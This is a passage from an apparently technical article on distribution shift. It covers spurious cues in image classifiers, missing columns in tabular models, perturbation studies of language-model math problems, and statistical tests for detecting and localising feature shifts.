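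One of Nastl and Hardt's robustness checks comes closer to testing sparsity. They drew 500 random subsets of features per task and looked for any that clearly outperformed the full set in the target domain. They found none, except in the task of predicting whether a student at a new school will answer a question correctly. There, every subset that outperformed the full set left out the skill that the question tests. That pattern would fit a shift that mainly disturbed this one feature, but Nastl and Hardt don't explain it, and they note that the skill is among the clearest causes in their study.

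## How trained models respond in experiments

California and Texas differ in hundreds of ways, so the census experiment couldn't show which change lowered the accuracy. To avoid this, researchers alter one part of the input, such as the background of a photo, a column of a table or a clause in a word problem, and leave the rest alone. They then know what changed, though they still have to work out why the accuracy fell.

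### How a model comes to depend on a cue

A model learns to use any feature that lowers its training loss (the penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions), even if the feature has no lasting connection to the label. The widely used Waterbirds dataset shows how this can go wrong. Its images are photos of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto scenes of water or land, and the scene usually matches the bird in training.

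Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scene matches the bird in 95 percent of training photos, and that the bird's shape alone points to the right class in 90 percent, with the two kinds of error independent. Let the label y, the shape f and the scene b each be +1 for water and −1 for land. The model computes a score and pays a loss:

$$s=w_f f+w_b b,\qquad \text{loss}=\ln(1+e^{-ys})$$

Training starts with both weights at zero, where increasing either weight lowers the loss at a rate equal to half the average product of its feature and the label. That average product is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for scene, so the first step raises the scene weight slightly more. Further training moves the weights towards the values with the lowest loss, which are ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2 for shape and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for scene. At those values, the average loss is 0.12, compared with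 0.33 for the best model that uses shape alone.

The scene's weight (2.9) is larger than the shape's (2.2), so the model follows the scene whenever the two disagree. It is right on 95 percent of training photos. If the birds in deployment appear against random scenes, its accuracy falls to 50 percent, while a model that used only shape would still be right 90 percent of the time. If the scene had matched in only 80 percent of training photos, its weight would have been about 1.4, and the model would have followed the shape. Random scenes would then have changed its confidence but not its predictions. The change to random scenes is a sparse joint shift, as defined earlier, with the scene as the shift set, provided we count the scene as one feature rather than thousands of pixels.

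Accuracy can fall for two other reasons when an experimenter alters a feature. The new value may lie outside the training range, as the yellow pixel did and a plain black background would. Or the alteration may change the correct answer, so that the model is right to change its prediction and the original label is wrong. An experimenter can rule out unfamiliar values by using only values that occurred in training, and can check the labels by asking people to solve the altered examples.

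### Photos with new backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from their backgrounds in photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They grouped the photos into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and pasted each object onto a background from a different photo. In one test set the new background came from a photo of the same class, and in another from a photo of a random class. They tested five classifiers trained on all of ImageNet and five trained only on photos of the nine classes. The table gives the accuracy of the weakest and strongest classifier in each group.

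| Classifier | Original photos | New background, same class | New background, random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes, weakest | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% |
| Nine classes, strongest | 97.6% | 91.0% | 78.0% |
| All of ImageNet, weakest | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% |
| All of ImageNet, strongest | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% |

The strongest nine-class model loses 19.6 points between the original photos and the random backgrounds. It loses 6.6 of those points even when the new background belongs to the right class and so isn't misleading, probably because cutting and pasting produces images unlike any in training. The other 13 points measure how much the model relies on the background's class. This reliance ranges from 13 to 22 points among the nine-class models and from 6 to 14 among those trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues checked whether finer classes or more photos explained the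 difference between the two groups and found no evidence for either.

Models can learn to classify images from backgrounds alone. Models trained only on backgrounds classified 40 to 50 percent of test images correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. For 87.5 percent of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class. A single insect background could make the classifier label up to 52 percent of objects from other classes as insects.

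More accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds. The worked example suggests one reason. If the bird's shape predicted the class correctly in 98 percent of photos, its weight would be about 3.9, more than the scene's. Xiao and colleagues also trained a model on photos with random backgrounds, which did not help to predict the class. On new photos with random backgrounds, this model was 17.3 points more accurate than one trained on the original photos. It was less accurate on the original photos, where the background helps to predict the class.

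Plain backgrounds remove misleading scenery but are unfamiliar to the model. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao and colleagues show an insect that a standard network recognises in the original photo, and even from the background alone, but misclassifies against black. The networks they tested are now several years old, but choosing a neutral background is still difficult. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, places cut-out objects on three control backgrounds: black, white and random noise with roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail found in natural images. If a model fails on only one of the three, the cause is probably that particular background rather than the loss of the original scene.

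### Correlated, scarce and unseen values

A cue can mislead because it was correlated with the label, but a model can also fail because it rarely or never saw some value of a feature. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, varied these conditions separately. They described each image by two attributes, the label and one other, such as the shape and colour of a drawn figure. In the test set, every combination was equally common. The training set departed from this in one of three ways:

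- Spurious correlation: most ellipses are blue and most hearts are red, with a limited number of exceptions.
- Low-data drift: only a handful of the figures are red, whatever their shape.
- Unseen data shift: none of the figures is red.

Spurious correlation changes p(label | attribute), while the other two conditions, scarce and unseen attribute values, change p(attribute). Reweighting can compensate for scarce values but not for unseen ones, and it increases sampling noise.

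Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets, including tissue scans from different hospitals and pictures from wildlife cameras. They reported the results as percentage changes from a standard network or as ranks, so the main figures show which methods help but not how much each shift lowers accuracy.

When an attribute was spuriously correlated with the label, the most consistent gains came from a generative network that redraws each training image with a different value of that attribute. For example, redrawing blue ellipses in red weakens the link between colour and shape, so relying on colour lowers the loss less. When some values were scarce, pretraining on ImageNet worked best. When some values were missing from training, pretraining and standard image augmentation (random changes to the training images) ranked highest. No method was best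 in every case, and pretraining did not always help on the tissue scans or the wildlife pictures.

The effect of an unseen value also depended on the task. Every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name a figure's colour, but unseen colours caused errors when the task was to name its shape. Random colour changes during training were essential on two datasets of simple objects but reduced accuracy on the tissue scans. Wiles and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps when it imitates how images really vary, and can otherwise waste the model's capacity.

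### Tables with a missing or recoded column

In a table, an experimenter can change one column and leave the others untouched. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) used 12 datasets and 24 models to study columns that are present in training but missing in deployment, as when a sensor breaks. They filled each missing numerical column with its training average and each missing categorical column with its most common value, so every filled-in value was familiar on its own.

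Removing a single column lowered accuracy more when that column had a stronger correlation with the label. Removing a weakly correlated column sometimes improved accuracy. Removing sets of columns caused a loss in accuracy that grew roughly in line with the sum of the columns' correlations with the label, with a correlation of 0.74 between the sum and the loss.

The next table shows how much accuracy six of the models lost on average, as a percentage of their accuracy with all columns present. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are ensembles of decision trees. The multilayer perceptron and NODE are neural networks. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, which learns from many tables and can then make predictions for a new one without retraining.

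| Model | Two classes, 20% of columns missing | Two classes, 40% missing | Several classes, 20% missing | Several classes, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 6.5% | 19.2% | 4.7% | 14.4% |
| XGBoost | 7.6% | 21.8% | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| CatBoost | 3.5% | 10.5% | 4.3% | 12.3% |
| TabPFN | 4.8% | 11.8% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 2.4% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| NODE | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

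NODE lost the least accuracy when columns were missing, but it had less to lose, since it ranked only 22nd of the 24 models on both kinds of task with all columns. CatBoost lost a larger percentage, yet on two-class tasks it ranked second with all columns and first with a fifth of them missing. The choice between models should therefore depend on the accuracy that remains once columns are missing.

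Some of the loss is unavoidable because the missing column contained information. But Cheng and colleagues found that models trained directly on the reduced tables did consistently better than models trained on full tables, so retraining can avoid part of the loss. As a linear example, suppose the label is y = x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If x₂ disappears and we replace it with its mean, the original model predicts x₁ and has a mean squared error of 1. A retrained model would predict 1.8x₁, because x₁ also carries information about x₂, and its error would be 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Nearly two-thirds of the original model's error therefore comes from keeping the old weights.

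*TabFSBench* contains no standard linear models, and filling gaps with averages doesn't test recoded or corrupted values, but we can calculate their effect. Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.05 to its score for each centimetre of height, and a software update starts to record height in metres. A person of 175 cm becomes 1.75, so the score falls by 0.05 × 173.25 ≈ 8.7, which would turn a predicted probability of 50 percent into less than 0.02 percent. A larger corruption would cause a larger error. A decision tree only compares height with thresholds learned in training, perhaps between 150 and 190. It would lose the information in height and treat everyone as very short, but its predictions would be no more extreme than those for the shortest people in the training data.

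There is less evidence on newer foundation models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of attack. On clean data, TabPFN's average score is 0.854 and XGBoost's is 0.828. These fall to 0.828 and 0.782 under the attack that widens the gap most, and to 0.756 and 0.737 under the most damaging attack, where the difference is within the margin of error. Judging by their names, the attacks involve added noise, poisoned data and recoded values, not a change to one column.

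TabPFN may cope with a missing column, since *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) suggests that models of this type may be able to infer poor or missing values from relationships elsewhere in the table. TabPFN also reads the training rows each time it makes predictions, so a user could delete the broken column from those rows and run the model again. Cheng and colleagues instead filled the gap with an average.

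### Word problems with new names and numbers

Researchers can test language models by changing a problem's surface details while keeping its logic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a popular test set, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 had higher accuracy on the original problems than the centre of their range on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, fell from 88.0 to 82.1 percent. Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers.

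Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models match problems to similar ones in their training data rather than reason formally. They also suggested that the original problems may have leaked into the training data (contamination). This would inflate accuracy on the original problems, so part of any drop would reflect that inflation rather than a failure on the new versions.

They were also surprised by how much accuracy varied between the 50 sets of new versions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, attributes much of that variation to sampling noise. If a model has a 74 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.74 × 0.26) ≈ 4.4 points, so scores between about 65 and 83 would not be unusual. Llama-3-8B solved 74 of the original problems, and its scores on the new sets ranged from about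 69 to 81.

The new problems may also contain harder arithmetic. In the one template that *GSM-Symbolic* prints in full, a child has 62 toys in the original problem, but the new versions draw that number from 100 to 500. The analysis in ICLR Blogposts measured how often two models correctly add numbers of different lengths and used the results to estimate the effect on this template. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1 percent of the time with the new ranges and 86.6 percent with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama-3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

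Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models. Their statistical analysis gives each template its own level of difficulty, because 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent tests. Under this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. Across the whole dataset, the new problems also had larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

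The remaining failures had more than one cause. The drop for phi-2, a small model, disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that its own arithmetic was weak. Two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, had a significant drop only with the original prompt format. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for this except patterns learned from training data. Models without a significant drop may still be affected. At 80 percent accuracy, a score on 100 original problems has a standard error of 4 points, so the test could miss a modest drop. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and predate 2025.

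Small samples can also mislead in tests of newer models. *INDUCTION* (2026) renames the symbols in 30 logic problems. Accuracy falls from 40.0 to 33.3 percent for Gemini 3 and rises from 66.7 to 73.3 percent for GPT-5.2. Each change is a net difference of two problems.

### Clauses that should not matter

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding one irrelevant clause to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185. On problems of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent, and Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65 percent. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra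 clause generally did not restore their accuracy.

The third explanation, a changed answer, is a serious possibility here because readers normally assume that a word problem mentions a fact for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered problems, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new clauses. With all 945 included, the large drop in accuracy returned. GPT-5.5 then checked each clause and classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that goods with two stated prices "were on sale for €12 each" the month before. On the 117 remaining problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

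This suggests that many of the apparent errors were reasonable readings of ambiguous problems. But the auditors were language models, and a clause that misleads one model may lead another to call it ambiguous, so the audit could have removed some of the hardest fair problems along with the unfair ones. The two auditors also agreed poorly, with GPT-5.5 keeping 12 percent of the clauses and Claude Opus keeping 36 percent, but the drop was insignificant whichever auditor's selection was used.

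*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) uses human checks of a random sample of its altered problems and still finds a drop in accuracy. It also separates the effect of the irrelevant clause's meaning from the effects of its length and numbers. Adding a clause of similar length with no digits had no measurable effect. Adding a clause with the same number as the irrelevant one, but in a context that invited no calculation, lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when models answered directly and by 5.2 when they worked step by step. The irrelevant clause lowered it by roughly 10 points in both cases. A stray number therefore lowers accuracy by itself, and a context that seems to call for a calculation lowers it further.

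Newer models seem less affected by irrelevant clauses, at least in English. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds increasing amounts of distracting context to the 100 problems used to build *GSM-Symbolic*. Accuracy collapses for GPT-4o-mini but not for the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet in *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both lose about 20 percent of their accuracy when a problem contains two irrelevant statements. The language could explain the difference, but so could harder problems or more ambiguous distractors. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test models on the same checked problems in both languages.

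## Detecting that something has changed

The researchers in those experiments knew what they had altered. In deployment, an analyst usually has only unlabeled samples of source and target inputs, and must decide whether both samples came from the same distribution. Statisticians call this two-sample testing.

The null hypothesis is that the input distribution has not changed, p(x) = q(x). A test measures the difference between the samples with one number, the test statistic, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and analysts often set it at 5 percent. The power is the probability of an alarm when a particular shift has occurred. Lowering the threshold increases both, so a fair comparison requires tests with the same false-alarm rate. Because the data have no labels, these tests cannot detect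 a change that affects only the labels.

The z-score is a natural measure of a shift in a feature's average. It is the difference between the target and source means divided by the standard error of that difference. With n rows in each sample, a shift of δ standard deviations gives an average z-score of δ√(n/2). With 200 rows in each, a shift of half a standard deviation gives an average z-score of 5, and a shift of 0.03 standard deviations gives 0.3.

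### The largest change or the total change

Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each with a z-score that follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis. There are two obvious ways to combine the scores:

$$M=\max_i |z_i|,\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{1000} z_i^2$$

For the maximum test, the simplest threshold comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the target false-alarm rate by the number of features. Each feature's rate is 0.05/1000 = 0.00005, which corresponds to a z-score beyond 4.06 in either direction. The overall false-alarm rate is then 1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. For the sum test, S follows a chi-square distribution with mean 1,000 and standard deviation √2000 ≈ 44.7. It has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 1,075, so the threshold is 75 above the mean.

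If one feature shifts by 5 standard errors, its score has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, so it exceeds 4.06 with probability 0.83. The other 999 features can also exceed 4.06 by chance, which raises the power of the maximum test to 0.84. The shift adds only 5² = 25 to the mean of the sum S and raises its standard deviation to √(2000 + 4 × 25) ≈ 45.8. The threshold for S is still 50, or 1.08 standard deviations, above the new mean, so S exceeds it with probability 0.14.

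If every feature shifts by 0.3 instead, the mean of the sum rises by 1000 × 0.3² = 90, to 15 above the threshold. The standard deviation is now 48.6, so the power is 62 percent. The same shift barely affects the maximum. Each feature's chance of passing 4.06 rises from 5 to about 9.3 in 100,000, so the power is 1 − e^(−0.093), or 9 percent.

| Shift | Maximum test | Sum test |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, by 5 standard errors | 84% | 14% |
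| All 1,000 features, by 0.3 standard errors | 9% | 62% |

The sum of the per-feature scores includes the random variation of every feature, which can hide one large change. The maximum uses only the most extreme score, so many small changes barely affect it.

An analyst who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can run both tests, each at a 2.5 percent false-alarm rate. By the same arithmetic, the pair would detect the single large shift about 80 percent of the time and the dense one slightly more than half the time, so the analyst loses little power by guarding against both. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) gives a theoretical basis for combining the tests by showing that the two statistics become independent as the number of features grows, under conditions that allow some correlation between features.

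### How few is few

If k of d features shift by A standard errors each, the sum of squared z-scores rises by kA² on average, while its random variation is about √(2d). The sum test therefore works only when kA² is large compared with √d, which requires roughly √d shifted features when A is moderate. If only one feature shifts, A must be on the order of d^(1/4) for the sum test but only about √(2 ln d) for the maximum test, as Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) point out in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*. With a million features, d^(1/4) is about 32 and √(2 ln d) is about 5.3.

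With 1,000 features, we can calculate how far each shifted feature must move for a test to reach 80 percent power:

| Features that shift | Maximum test | Sum test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.34 |

The sum and maximum tests perform about equally well when 15 features shift, somewhat below √1000 ≈ 32. The square root describes the limit of very large d. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the sum test is then essentially optimal when more than about √d features shift. The maximum test is optimal when fewer than about d^(1/4) do. Between these thresholds, both tests can miss shifts that a better test would detect.

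Suppose 12 of the 1,000 features shift by 2.5. The maximum test then has a power of 55 percent and the sum test 50 percent. The number of fairly high scores also provides evidence of the shift. By chance, about 2.7 of 1,000 scores lie beyond 3 in either direction, and this shift raises the expected number to 6.4.

The statistician John Tukey proposed counting such scores in his 1976 class notes, where he told the story of a young psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results out of 250 tests at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey's name for this second look at a whole body of tests was "higher criticism". Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned it into a test that tries many cut-offs. Each feature has a p-value, the probability of a score at least as extreme as its own under the null hypothesis.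 If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the d p-values, the statistic is

$$HC=\max_{i\le \alpha_0 d}\;\frac{\sqrt d\,\big(i/d-p_{(i)}\big)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

where α₀ limits the search to the smaller p-values. At each cut-off, the formula compares the share of p-values that fall below it with the share expected by chance, in standard deviations. A single tiny p-value can make HC very large by accident, so Donoho and Jin recommend a version that ignores p-values below 1/d.

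They measure its performance against the best possible test. Let d^(1−β) features shift, with β between 1/2 and 1, and let each shift by √(2r ln d). The detection boundary is

$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\big)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

If r is below ρ*(β), no test does better than guessing as d grows. If r is above it, the false alarm and miss rates of higher criticism both go to zero, and the analyst doesn't need to know how many features shifted or how far. The maximum test attains the same boundary only when β is at least 3/4. Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from all the p-values, fails throughout the range that Donoho and Jin consider.

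These results describe what happens as the number of tests grows without limit, and they may not be a good approximation even when that number is very large. Donoho and Jin examine a case above the boundary, with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05. With a million tests, the excess at the best cut-off averages 1.64 standard deviations, below the approximate threshold of 2.29. With ten billion tests, the excess averages 2.29, but the threshold has risen to 2.50. For a table with a few dozen columns, the boundary can help in choosing which kind of test to use, but it is little help in predicting the test's power.

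The model is also simple, since it assumes that the scores are independent and that a shift changes only their average. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews extensions, including one where the shifted scores also differ in spread, which changes the boundary considerably. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), higher criticism reaches the boundary in many such models, but it is unclear whether it can do so when each observation is a vector rather than a single number.

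### Correlated features

Real features are rarely independent, and even weak correlation can make the sum test raise too many false alarms. If every pair of the 1,000 features has a correlation of 0.1, S still averages 1,000 under the null hypothesis, but its standard deviation rises from 45 to about 148. A threshold of 1,075 then gives a false-alarm rate of nearly 20 percent instead of 5 percent.

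The Bonferroni threshold keeps false alarms at or below 5 percent however the features are correlated, but it can lose power. In the extreme case of 1,000 copies of one feature, a threshold of 1.96 would be enough. A permutation test controls false alarms without this loss of power. It pools the rows from source and target, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and sets the threshold from the resulting statistics. Keeping each row whole preserves the correlations between features. The test requires the rows to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which may not hold for successive readings from one sensor.

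Correlation between features can also make a shift easier to detect. *Two-sample test of high dimensional means under dependence* (Cai, Liu and Xia, 2014) multiplies the data by the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, before looking for the largest difference. In effect, this subtracts from each feature whatever the other features predict. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8, and only the first one's mean shifts, by 3 standard errors. Subtracting 0.8 times the second feature's score from the first's removes much of the noise they share and leaves a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The shift is now 3/0.6 = 5 standard errors, which is enough to pass the threshold of 4.06 most of the time.

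The same step can weaken the evidence if the second feature follows the first, as card payments followed region in the shop. If the first shifts by 5, the second shifts by 0.8 × 5 = 4, and after the subtraction the scores average (5 − 0.8 × 4)/0.6 = 3 and (4 − 0.8 × 5)/0.6 = 0. The zero is useful for localisation because the second feature is indeed outside the shift set, but the original scores were stronger evidence that something had shifted. Cai and colleagues found their test particularly powerful when the difference in means is itself sparse, and a sparse shift set doesn't guarantee a sparse difference in means.

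The precision matrix also has to be estimated, which is difficult when there are more features than rows. *Distribution and correlation free two-sample test of high-dimensional means* (2019) instead proposes a test of means that permits arbitrary correlations and very unequal sample sizes.

### Changes that no single feature shows

Per-feature tests cannot detect the shift in the earlier example, where two evenly split binary features always agree in the source and always disagree in the target. This is true at any sample size, whether the tests use the maximum, the sum or higher criticism.

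Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole rows. It takes the average similarity of pairs within the source, adds the average within the target, and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs with one row from each. A common choice of similarity is exp(−D/σ), where D is the squared distance between two rows and σ sets the scale. In the example, every source row differs from every target row in exactly one feature. With a = exp(−1/σ), the within-sample averages are (1 + a²)/2 each and the cross-sample average is a, so

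$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=(1+a^2)-2a=(1-a)^2$$

For σ = 1, this is about 0.40. But analysts often set σ to the typical squared distance between rows, which grows with the number of features. Among 1,000 random binary features, two rows typically differ in about 500. With σ = 500, a is 0.998 and (1 − a)² is only 0.000004, and the unrelated features reduce it further. Like the sum test, MMD with this kind of similarity can miss a sparse change among many irrelevant features.

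Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) show the strength of such tests in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, using artificial data streams from five generators. The distribution of the features stayed fixed while the rule linking them to the label changed. MMD and tests on random combinations of columns detected the change in all five. A maximum test over single columns missed it entirely in two, even though the label was among its columns. The experiment required true labels. A fixed model's predictions could not replace them, because they depend only on the features, whose distribution did not change.

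### Comparisons of detectors

Later work often starts from the comparison by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) in *Failing Loudly*. They used two sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photos, and altered the target sample by adding noise, rotating or enlarging images, removing examples of one class, or making tiny adversarial changes meant to fool a classifier. Most alterations affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images. They then tested for a shift at the 5 percent level with between 10 and 10,000 target images, over five random splits of the data.

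Some detectors compared raw pixels, and others compared compressed versions of the images. When testing features one at a time, Rabanser and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, with a Bonferroni correction. This is a maximum test that responds to any change in a feature's distribution, not only in its mean. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the detectors found.

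| Detector | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each raw pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on each output of an image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on the output of an untrained compression network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell source from target | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD, despite the heavy correction for multiple tests. Testing the classifier's outputs worked best overall. Each image has only ten outputs, so the correction is mild, and the outputs combine small changes in many pixels if those changes affect the classifier. The weakest noise went undetected 90 percent of the time, even with 10,000 images.

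*Failing Loudly* doesn't settle whether maximum or sum tests are better for sparse shifts, because its percentages measure how many images were altered, not how many features. Adding noise to a tenth of the images can still affect every pixel. Pullu and colleagues recently reproduced three of the detectors, and their results differed from the originals by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports a small experiment closer to the sparse case, using a census table with 14 features. Singh gradually shifted only the age column and compared daily batches with a fixed reference sample. When the full shift was 20 years, KS tests raised an alarm on 90 percent of the days after the shift began, a logistic regression trained to separate reference from current data did so on 46 percent, and MMD did so on none. When the full shift was 5 years, the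 rate fell to 30 percent for KS and zero for the logistic regression.

The result fits the theory, but with only 14 features, dilution probably doesn't explain why MMD failed completely. Singh used default similarity settings and doesn't mention rescaling the columns. One column is a survey weight with values in the hundreds of thousands, so it may have dominated every distance between rows.

### Repeated tests and harmless alarms

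A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate that runs every day for 30 days has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent rate by the number of days as well as the number of features. For 1,000 features, this raises the threshold from 4.06 to 4.79 and lowers the chance that a feature shifted by 5 exceeds it on a given day from 83 to 58 percent.

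Singh's false-alarm figures are hard to interpret on this point. If the features are independent, fourteen uncorrected KS tests a day should produce an alarm on about half of all days. Singh reports fewer than one false alarm a month, with identical figures for the corrected and uncorrected versions, so the software probably applied a correction in both. The results are clearer for the population stability index, a measure popular in credit scoring that compares the difference between histograms with a fixed threshold. It raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 rows, on 1.6 days with 200 rows, and on none with 500.

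With a fixed schedule of tests, the analyst must also choose the sample size before knowing how large the shift will be. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the analyst can check after each new row and still keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. They monitor the share of predictions with large errors, using a second model to estimate which predictions those are. Their guarantee depends on the second model not misclassifying accurate predictions as large errors more often in deployment than before.

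They monitor errors because a correct alarm can be useless. With two million rows in each sample, a shift of 0.005 standard deviations gives an average z-score of 5, the same as a shift of half a standard deviation with 200 rows in each. The evidence is equally strong, but the smaller shift would affect few models. Rabanser and colleagues' tests reported a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, largely because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, though the difference appeared harmless to the classifier. When they split photos of 100 objects by viewing angle, the tests also detected a clear shift that did not reduce accuracy.

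Useless alarms can also come from columns that behave like identifiers. Pullu and colleagues inserted an artificial change into a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and ran KS tests on each column. The tests raised an alarm in all 50 windows, before and after the change, even though they used at most 20,000 rows per window. Pullu and colleagues attribute the alarms to identifier-like columns. They took the first rows of each window instead of a random selection, so these columns differed from the reference regardless of what customers did. One such column is enough to keep a maximum test permanently above its threshold.

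A scalable version of MMD did better on the same table. It detected 80.4 percent of windows affected by a strong change, with false alarms in 3.2 percent of the others. But the change was in an artificial label that Pullu and colleagues had added as a column. The features did not change, so the result is little evidence of how well the test works without labels. When the change altered fewer than 0.6 percent of those labels, neither this test nor the next best could reliably tell affected windows from unaffected ones.

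Some recent monitors are designed to ignore harmless changes. *What Changed?* (2026) describes WATCH, which adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm when the relation between the features and the label changes or when inputs fall outside the range seen in training. It tracks how unusual each example is for the deployed model, so it can react to a shift in a single feature that matters to the model and ignore a larger shift that doesn't.

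## Finding which features changed

An alarm shows that source and target differ, but someone who has to repair a sensor or question a data supplier also needs to know which columns to check. Identifying the features in the shift set is called localisation. It is harder than detection because many weak signals can together justify an alarm even if none is convincing alone. In the earlier example, where 12 of 1,000 features shifted by 2.5 standard errors, the maximum test raised an alarm 55 percent of the time. Each shifted feature has a 6 percent chance of passing the threshold of 4.06, so the test identifies 0.7 of the 12 on average. Lowering the threshold to 3 identifies 3.7 of them, along with 2.7 features that didn't shift. MMD doesn't identify individual features because it compares whole rows.

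More data would make weak signals easier to detect, but it would not resolve the dependence between features. In the shop, card payments rose only because the mix of regions changed, so the analyst has to decide whether payment counts as a changed feature. The main localisation methods handle this case differently.

### Testing each feature given the others

Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, consider an attacker who controls some of the sensors in a network. By replaying an old recording, the attacker can give a sensor's readings their usual distribution. But the attacker can't see the other sensors, so the replayed readings no longer move with theirs. Tests on single columns miss this. Kulinski and colleagues instead test whether each feature keeps its distribution given all the others. If x₋ⱼ stands for every feature except xⱼ, the null hypothesis for feature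 j is that

$$q(x_j\mid x_{-j})=p(x_j\mid x_{-j})\quad\text{for every } x_{-j}$$

This test is closely related to the density ratio, which factors as

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{q(x_j\mid x_{-j})}{p(x_j\mid x_{-j})}\cdot\frac{q(x_{-j})}{p(x_{-j})}$$

If the null hypothesis holds, the first factor is 1 and the ratio doesn't depend on xⱼ. The converse also holds, by the summing argument used earlier for sparse joint shift. So if every combination of values can occur, the ratio depends on exactly the features for which the null hypothesis is false. In the shop example, the distribution of region given payment changed but the distribution of payment given region did not, so the test should reject the null hypothesis only for region.

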